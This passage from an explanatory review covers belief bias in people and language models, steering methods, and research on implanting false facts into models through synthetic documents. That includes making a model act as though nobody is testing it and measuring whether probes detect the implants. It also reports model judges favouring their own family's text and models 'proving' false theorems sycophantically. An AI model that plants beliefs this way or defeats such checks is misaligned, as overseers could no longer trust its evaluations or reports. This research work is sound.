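| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Students who saw only the premises showed the same effect, so the long passages did not cause it. The effect persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that students should say yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed.

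Belief mattered more for invalid arguments than for valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to be logically necessary. The premises about cigarettes don't contradict the conclusion, so people may think they can go with what they believe. Evans and colleagues pointed out that the unbelievable conclusions they used were only mildly unbelievable, which may have made them easier to accept when they followed from the premises.

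In the third experiment, d′, the signal detection measure of how well students told valid arguments from invalid ones, was about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. The criterion, which is lower when students accept conclusions more readily, was −0.9 for believable conclusions and 0.7 for unbelievable ones. Students were apparently both readier to accept believable conclusions and worse at judging whether they followed. But unequal variance in the evidence for valid and invalid arguments can distort d′, and in 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief bias is a response bias, in which case believability would change only the criterion.

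### Models and people on the same problems

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2022) made the first broad comparison of people and language models. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. They later extended the work to newer models, and the version described here covers five models, including GPT-3.5 and several of Google's PaLM 2 models.

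The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with one of two endings. The right ending, that seas are smaller than puddles, is false in the real world. People and models were both highly accurate, and content had no significant effect on the accuracy of either.

Syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, regardless of the logic. People and most of the models were more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. The same individual problems also tended to be difficult for people and models.

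The third task was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. People have to choose the cards that could show that the rule is false. The answer is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. They do better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

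In the new experiment, people scored close to chance overall, though the slowest 15 percent did better on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better on realistic rules, although for two of them the difference was not quite statistically significant. The puzzle has no conclusion to believe, so these results show that a familiar situation helps, but they don't show that a believable conclusion misleads.

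Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. Models may copy the mistakes people make in their training text. Or they may learn which statements are usually true, because that helps them predict text, and then rely on that knowledge even when the task is to ignore it. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

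In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten newer open models on syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each model either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table compares how often two of the models and the students from the third 1983 experiment accepted each kind of argument.

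| Argument | Students | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 91% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 53% | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 67% | 33% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 6% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The study measures the content effect as the average increase in acceptance when the conclusion is believable:

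content effect = ½ × [(increase for valid arguments) + (increase for invalid arguments)]

By this measure, the effect was about 50 percentage points for the students. With reasoning, it fell from 35 points to 10 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 points to 1 for Qwen3-14B. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B seldom accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions. It mostly erred by rejecting good arguments for unbelievable ones, much as a Bayesian reader wrongly rejects surprising truths.

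Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies. The best four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, judged at least 99 percent of the arguments correctly, so any content effect in them must be very small. But the researchers found a belief bias of 28 percentage points in Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model trained to reason before answering.

That figure is probably an artefact. It is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. The researchers also counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so, judging by the totals, 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the second were valid. Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected 57 percent of valid arguments and nearly all invalid ones. A model that rejected arguments at these rates regardless of content would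 score about 87 percent on the first group and 57 percent on the second, a gap of 30 points.

Reasoning also helped in a test of conclusions that new information can overturn. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) found that models held on to their earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly labelled the new information as weakening the conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. Switching on extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

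### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the content effect in the models' internal states. They found directions by subtraction, as Lepori and colleagues did for plausible events, but used the state just before the model answered "valid" or "invalid":

validity direction = average state before "valid" − average state before "invalid"

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether conclusions such as "Some dogs are cats" were true or false. In both cases, they sorted the states by the model's answers rather than by the correct answers.

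To test whether a direction affected the model's answers, the researchers added it to the model's internal state or subtracted it, whichever pushed against the answer the model would have given. Doing this in the later stages of processing reversed nearly all of the answers.

The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. As a control, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category contains another. Those similarities were all between −0.17 and 0.13.

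Part of the match may come from the meanings of the answer words. The researchers measured the directions late in processing, when a model is close to choosing its next word, and "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless". The control tasks rule out a general direction for positive answers, but they don't rule out this effect of word meaning.

Adding the plausibility direction could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. Models whose two directions were more similar tended to show larger content effects. In a regression over 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a content effect about 6 percentage points larger.

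But the directions were about equally similar whether or not the models reasoned first, while the content effect was much smaller when they did. The overlap may make the error possible, but it can't explain why reasoning reduces it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises, so models see few valid arguments for false conclusions.

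Finally, they tried to separate the two judgements. They subtracted the average state during the true-or-false task from the average state during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged arguments. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable.

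For Qwen3-14B, the study reports that the content effect fell from 21 points to 4 and accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent. The 96.7 figure is identical to the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, so it may be a copying error.

### Steering models toward logic

Activation steering means changing a model's internal state while it works. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it against content effects in eight small models. They averaged the internal states that led to correct judgements, subtracted the average of those that led to wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state on new problems.

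Steering worked well for some models. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58 to 74 percent, and its content effect, on a somewhat different measure, fell from 44 to 6. But two models did not improve when they answered without examples. In one of them, adding the difference made the model better on invalid arguments and worse on valid ones, and subtracting it did the reverse, so steering mostly changed how readily the model answered "valid".

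The researchers therefore chose the direction of the push based on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the model's state with stored states from arguments known to be valid or invalid. If most of the nearest matches are valid arguments, it pushes toward "valid", and otherwise toward "invalid". With K-CAST, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78 to 93 percent, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.

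Much of that improvement must come from the comparison with known examples, which is in effect a second test of validity. The comparison shows that the model's internal states contained information about validity that its answers did not reflect, but it may not help with argument forms missing from the stored examples. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a small network to convert the internal state for a sentence like "All flowers need water" into the state for "All X need Y".

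A system can also judge validity outside the language model. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scored systems on 960 syllogisms for both accuracy and freedom from content effects. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) earned a perfect score by translating each syllogism into a code for its logical form and looking up the code in a table of the 24 valid forms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that Qwen 3 4B had a large content effect on its own but was useful for translating arguments for a logic program. These methods suit problems with a known logical form, which most arguments in ordinary documents don't have.

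### Mistaking a known fact for an implied one

A related error occurs when a model judges that a text implies a statement because the statement appeared in its training data. McKenna, Li and colleagues called this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They tested for it by replacing the verb in a premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

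The researchers separately asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. When a model had labelled a conclusion true, it was about twice as likely to wrongly label it as implied by a random premise (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). The researchers could not search the training data, so they measured which conclusions the models labelled true, not which ones appeared in that data. About one in ten of the random premises did imply the conclusion, but that is too few to explain the difference.

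The bias also made models miss good inferences about unfamiliar claims. "India exports tons of rice" implies that India exports rice, and the inference is just as valid if Helsinki and apples replace India and rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92 percent of such inferences with the original names but 55 percent after the researchers substituted other well-known names at random. With obscure names it recognised 67 percent, so knowing a lot about a name seems to have made it harder for the model to reason about a new claim.

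Attestation bias isn't an effect of typicality, because Bush's career is a particular fact rather than something typical of Texans. But models also favored conclusions with common wording. When the researchers hid the names, models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to accept a false inference if its conclusion used a more common expression than its premise. This shortcut usually works because a specific word like "sprinting" implies a general one like "running", and general words are more common.

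*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to use the bias instead of removing it. The model generates other versions of the question that are about real facts, and the method uses the model's answers to these as extra evidence.

Newer models are better at setting stored facts aside. Telling the 2023 models to ignore what they had memorized made little difference, whereas GPT-5.5 and four other recent models always gave a document's false answer when told to use only the document. But those documents contained an answer. If a staff handbook doesn't mention sick pay, a model has to detect that the answer is missing and not fill in the usual policy. Step-by-step reasoning should help, as it does with syllogisms, though a question about a handbook is less obviously a test of logic.

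### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Models can also go wrong when a task is a slight variation on a common one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that next-word training leaves models better at common tasks and at producing common answers, even when how common they are shouldn't matter.

One task was to decode a message by shifting each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message used a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

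GPT-4 also decoded 51 percent of hidden messages made of probable word sequences but only 13 percent of improbable ones. When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that people write far more often.

In these cases GPT-4 replaced the right answer with more ordinary text, but its errors did not always come from solving a familiar task instead of the one it was given. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2 and the Fahrenheit formula gives 622.4, so GPT-4 had made a mistake in the unfamiliar calculation rather than used the familiar formula.

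A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. But its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. And when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model did better on the common task, alphabetical order, than on the rare one, reverse alphabetical order.

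o1-preview scored 100 percent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent at the rarer task of forming them from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the rarer task. Near-perfect accuracy can therefore hide the effect of how common a task is.

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are much stronger than o1-preview, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs. Many can also run code, which decodes a strange message as easily as an ordinary one. Reasoning has helped less with altered pictures. In the 2025 tests with five-legged animals, reasoning improved accuracy only up to a point, probably because the models could not reliably see the extra leg.

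### When believability should count

Outside a logic test, people usually want to know whether a conclusion is true, not whether it follows from the premises. In *Uncertain deduction* (2015), Evans and a different group of colleagues argued that asking people to assume the premises and classify statements as true or false is a poor match for real-world reasoning. They were not surprised that people without special training do badly at such tasks.

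An unbelievable conclusion can be a good reason to doubt the premises. If an argument is valid, its premises cannot all be true unless its conclusion is true, so

P(all premises true) ≤ P(conclusion true)

Someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that whales walk should think it no more likely that both premises are true. The sensible response is to reject "All mammals walk", but calling the argument invalid would still be a mistake.

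An invalid argument can also provide some evidence for its conclusion. Learning that an unknown thing needs water makes it more likely to be a flower, because it rules out rocks. Steering a model to ignore content could therefore make it worse at tasks that need knowledge of the world. Valentino and colleagues tested their steered models on problems where strict logic and sensible inference can give different answers. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 92 to 86 percent, while the accuracy of the other two models changed little.

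Believability should not count when someone asks what a text or a set of premises establishes, such as when they check a proof or audit a record. Suppose a safety file says that every building that passed inspection has working alarms, and that a particular building has working alarms. A model might conclude that this building passed inspection. That is plausible, but the file doesn't establish it, because a building with working alarms could have failed for a blocked exit.

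If the model's answer is that the file supports the claim, the manager may count the same plausibility twice. Suppose she already thought the odds were 4 to 1 that the building had passed, and she treats the model's answer as 3 to 1 evidence for it. Her odds rise to 12 to 1, which raises her probability from 80 to 92 percent. If the model's answer was based only on how often such buildings pass, which she had already taken into account, she has become more confident without learning anything.

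## Are plausible falsehoods easier to train into a model?

Developers can train a language model to treat a false claim as true, and this works better for plausible falsehoods than for absurd ones. Plausibility itself may not be the reason, because absurd claims also tend to contradict much more of what the model has already learned.

A false statement in a prompt affects only that conversation, but one trained into a model is stored in its weights and can affect any later answer. Safety researchers sometimes implant false facts on purpose, for example to make a model act as though nobody is testing it, or to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors.

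### Implanting a fact with documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a method called synthetic document finetuning. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false fact is true. One such fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model uses the description to list kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then comes up with specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, much as in its original training.

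For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document made the model less likely to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on one false fact at a time.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less compute, prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a small part of the model's weights so that a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, leads to a different answer.

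The 24 false facts fell into four groups. The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends.

| Group | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 "Liberation Day" tariffs within days |
| Conceivable past events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four |
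| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

The results for the first group call for some caution. Many of its false versions deny surprising events that happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the model often favoured the false version before any training. The published list also includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which did take place, so the list may mistakenly give the true version of some events.

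### Using a false fact and defending it

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measure it by testing whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, still asserts it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements.

For the first test, the researchers gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but never came up directly. The model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and they left out ambiguous answers.

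Models used most of the facts given to them in documents or prompts, even several steps away from the original claim. They used egregious facts less reliably, particularly in practical tasks such as writing code. Editing the weights directly mostly failed for every group of facts. It could change one answer without changing the rest of what the model wrote about the subject.

In the second test, the researchers told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up, but models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the egregious facts. When challenged about the Kansas vote, for example, the trained model defended the false result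 by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented description.

A model could accept an egregious fact on one test and reject it on another. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and asked which was more likely, the models showed little belief in egregious facts, whether those facts had been introduced through documents or prompts.

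Reasoning step by step reduces the effect of believable conclusions on logic problems, but it made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues tested it with six facts in Qwen3-32B. They let the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed sides partway through at most about a tenth of the time. When it did, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious facts and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones.

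Reasoning did undo some implanted facts in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026). The models had learned edits such as "Japan's official language is Swedish." In some cases, a model gave the edited answer when it responded immediately, but when it reasoned first, it recalled the edit, called it fictional and returned to the original fact. The paper attributes this to the implausibility of the edits and to training that taught only the answers, without supporting context. Reasoning can expose a falsehood only if the model recalls something that conflicts with it, which is more likely for a claim about Japan's official language than for one about the vote on a single state amendment.

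### Comparing an implanted fact with genuine knowledge

A model could learn to repeat a false fact while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They first gave the model 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant. They recorded the internal state at the end of each statement and fitted a formula that separates the two kinds:

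P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · state + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the internal state, and b is a constant. The researchers then applied the probe to statements about the implanted fact. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the matching true statement as false. The probe's training had not covered gravity or baking, so it could produce this result only if the model represented these statements in the same way as its general knowledge.

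Facts from documents and facts from prompts both usually passed this test, though the most egregious ones did not. But prompted models often abandoned the same facts when challenged, so passing the test is not enough to establish deep belief.

The researchers therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not touched. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The training data included other implanted falsehoods, correctly labelled as false, so the probe could learn whatever set them apart. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not separate true from false just by detecting that a statement came from recent synthetic documents.

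This stricter probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five conceivable past events. It could still distinguish the subtle technical falsehoods from genuine knowledge, although they had held up well in conversation.

That does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved them. The researchers found that such a probe responds to features connected with false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also to features for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, which may be why the normality features helped the probe. A probe like this might therefore catch some falsehoods because they are unusual and miss typical ones.

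### Labels that say a document is false

Slocum and colleagues also tried putting a warning at the top of every training document. One version was a single sentence saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. Another also listed which parts were false. A third said the document was fake and came from "Makebelievistan".

The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model could recognise the warnings, and when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. Yet training on the documents still implanted the falsehoods.

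Part of the difference between the groups could come from measuring belief in percentages. Suppose training leaves a plausible falsehood with odds of 200 to 1 and an egregious one with odds of 2 to 1, and a warning divides both odds by 10. The probability of the plausible falsehood falls only from 99.5 to 95 percent, while that of the egregious one falls from 67 to 17 percent. But a careful reader who learned that someone had invented a document to mislead would give it no weight, so the plausible falsehood should have returned to its probability before training.

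One instruction did prevent belief across all the groups. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the instructions said the facts were false and told it to pretend otherwise. Once they removed those instructions, the model went back to giving true answers. They suggest it had learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document than in a conversation.

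Belief was also about equally strong whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. This is therefore only weak evidence that sounding right for the genre helps a falsehood during training as well as in a prompt.

Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models showed at least as much belief in the implanted facts as smaller ones. The method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on conversations instead of documents.

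### Training a model to believe its prompt

Implanting facts one at a time is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any fact in a special tag in its prompt as something it already knows. They generated about 10,000 false facts in the same four groups and wrote documents that assumed each one. During training, each document followed a tag containing its fact. They then put new facts in the tag and questioned the model as usual.

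A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate on unseen facts to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent, an average of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

In one test, the trained model also still repeated the false fact after two rebuttals in 47 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. Another test decoded each model's internal states into words and counted how many of the top ten were terms like "wrong" or "incorrect". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false fact and 0.01 for a true one, while the trained model averaged 0.01 for both. But training also made these words much less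 common for false statements outside the tag, so the model may have become worse at flagging falsehoods in general.

The result was weaker in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. With 1,000 or more training facts, it acted on the fact about 90 percent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of responses. Most of the time it appeared to believe the fact, it was following the tag. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the smaller model for not mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, but it could have only taught the model not to mention its source.

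On questions about consequences and estimates, the tag worked nearly as well as separate training for three of the four groups of facts, including egregious facts. For the fourth group, events after the training cutoff, it fell short on every test. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes them to the prompt.

The same kind of fact had been among the easiest to implant deeply when it came from training documents. A model therefore may not deeply believe a claim even when nothing contradicts it. People monitor their memories to work out whether they heard a word or only thought of it, and models may do something similar. If a model has seen an event only in the prompt, it is correct to name the prompt as the source. The scoring counts that answer as a failure of belief, although the model may accept the claim as readily as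 any other.

### Is plausibility the cause?

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by rule of thumb, and the groups differ both in plausibility and in how much training text contradicts them. No training text contradicts an event after the cutoff, some news reports contradict the false result in Kansas, and a huge number of textbooks, lectures and solved problems contradict the false law of gravity. The egregious facts might resist training because they sound absurd or because the model has seen so much evidence against them.

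The number of documents needed fits either explanation because, on the Bayesian account, a claim that starts out less probable needs more evidence, whatever made it improbable. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For conceivable past events and subtle falsehoods it was already high by 10,000, while for egregious facts it kept rising beyond that. Variety also mattered more for egregious facts, such as the claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment which most code reviewers skip over. The model expressed belief in this claim 80 percent of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50 percent of the time when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same total amount of training.

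Besides comparing the four groups, Slocum and colleagues tried to predict how well each of the 24 facts could be trained into the model. They first asked the model, before this training, to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, but the ratings were a weak predictor. Then they gave it questions with two answers, one true and one false, and measured the log-probability it assigned to the false one. This predicted success much better, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation.

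The better predictor, the probability of the false answer, reflects both how reasonable the falsehood sounds and how firmly the model knows the truth, because the two answers compete. The rating from 1 to 10 is closer to a measure of typicality. It predicted less well, but models may be poor at giving such ratings. The outcome was also the level of belief after training, not the change, so a falsehood that the model already favoured would score well even if training had no effect.

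An older experiment measured the two influences separately. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, used four editing methods to change 2,000 facts in each of three early models, two versions of GPT-2 and GPT-J. They measured how unexpected each new answer was before the edit:

perplexingness = −log P(new answer before the edit)

They used the same formula after the edit to measure how badly it had worked. In all 12 combinations of model and method, edits tended to be weaker when the new answer had been less probable beforehand. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64, and half were below 0.25, so the relationship was usually weak. The probability of the original answer had no significant relationship with how well the edit worked.

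This finding favours plausibility over contrary text as the explanation. If resistance came mainly from how firmly a model knew the old fact, facts with a more probable original answer should have been harder to change. But Ge and colleagues say that finding came from early efforts, and they give no figures for it. The probability of an answer is also only a rough guide to how much text supports it, and these short edits work differently from training on thousands of documents.

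Claims about events after the training cutoff can help separate the two explanations, because no training text can report that such an event did not happen. The collection by Sutradhar and Roger includes both ordinary and bizarre examples. In one, Tom Hanks retires from acting in February 2026 to focus on his pottery business. In another, physicists announce a month later that they have found a new fundamental force that acts only on particles moving faster than 90 percent of the speed of light. Researchers could ask people to rate how typical each event is, train separate models on equal numbers of documents about each one, and compare the changes in log-odds to account for different starting probabilities. If typical events were still easier to train in, contrary reports could not be the reason, although general knowledge of physics would still count against the new force.

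## Why do ordinary checks miss these errors, and which checks catch them?

As an invented example, suppose a model's drafts contain 100 errors that sound typical and 100 that sound odd. A check removes 90 percent of the odd errors but only 30 percent of the typical ones, which leaves 10 odd errors and 70 typical ones. The drafts now have 60 percent fewer errors, but seven in eight of the remaining errors sound typical. A second check that removes the same shares leaves 1 odd error and 49 typical ones.

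The model in this example made both kinds of error equally often. Anyone who studied only the checked drafts would wrongly conclude that most of its errors sound typical. These drafts would also be harder to proofread than their low error rate suggests, because people tend to overlook the errors that remain.

### Checks that look for unstable answers

Many automatic checks assume that a model's errors are unstable. If a model lacks a fact, it should give different answers when someone asks again, or give its answer a low probability. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures the first of these signs. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and calculates

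semantic entropy = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …]

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers with each meaning. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten answers split evenly among five meanings score about 1.6. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method detects a subset of false answers.

Measuring the entropy of sampled answers should miss many typical errors. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, no date is much more probable than the others, so its answers will vary. But suppose it gives "monthly" a probability of 0.97 when asked how often a particular building tests its fire alarms. Ten samples will all be "monthly" about 74 percent of the time, and the entropy will then be zero even if the building tests its alarms once a year.

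*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness with science and trivia questions. It defined an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows how often each check ranks an error above a correct answer, where guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

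| Check | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifiers reading two models' internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy measures agreement between samples, and Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for that agreement, so it was bound to fail on them. The lower scores of the other checks are more informative.

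Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer unstable errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These checks therefore miss a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

Models can also give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then added a chatty introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. With the introduction, the model got some of them wrong. Even with the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10 to 40 percent of the wrong answers counted as certain. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more correct answers.

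Neither study measured how typical the wrong answers were. The link to typicality is an inference from how the checks work, and some confident errors may be atypical.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on two fairly small models. They asked each question in many equivalent ways and called an error persistent if no version produced the right answer or an expression of doubt. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36 to 4 percent of all errors, mostly because the models expressed doubt instead. But detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50 percent of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 34 percent before. As in the invented example, the first check had removed the easier cases. Results varied widely between detectors, so the averages are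 only a rough guide.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. A grading model that favours probable text would give typical falsehoods an advantage, and having the same model grade the answers again would not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the models it tested preferred answers that were more predictable to them, and that predictability affected the models' choices more than people's.

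*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured a related bias in 9,312 comparisons. Models from four open families judged pairs of answers written by models from the same four families. Judges gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave them. Because this compares different judges on the same family's answers, a family with better answers would not make its judges look biased.

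Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own model family as to answers from other families. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61 percent. That is consistent with a preference for predictable text, but the correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the family effect. The judges were also choosing the better of two answers, so the study can't show that they would call a predictable falsehood true. Answer order was a larger problem, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of pairs.

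Newer model judges can be too generous to flawed work, though the best one tested in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) was accurate. The paper compared model judges with human graders on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs received a final human-reviewed score of 47 percent. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47 percent, but Claude itself gave them 59 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66 percent.

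### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics is a useful test of these checks because software can verify a fully formal proof. An ordinary written proof can sound right even when one step is wrong.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used a model to turn 2025 competition problems into false theorems. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reworded the theorems to sound as plausible as possible and removed the obviously false ones, leaving 504. One original problem asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function satisfies it, though none does.

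GPT-5 "proved" false theorems 29 percent of the time, the lowest rate among ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70 percent. On problems that required proofs, GPT-5's rate was 48 percent when it couldn't solve the original problem and 22 percent when it could. Weak knowledge therefore made the error more likely, but a model could also accept a false version of a theorem it could prove.

Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy because the user has asked for a proof. But the rates were up to 16 percentage points higher when the conversation made it look as though the model had proposed the theorem itself, so deference to the user's opinion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

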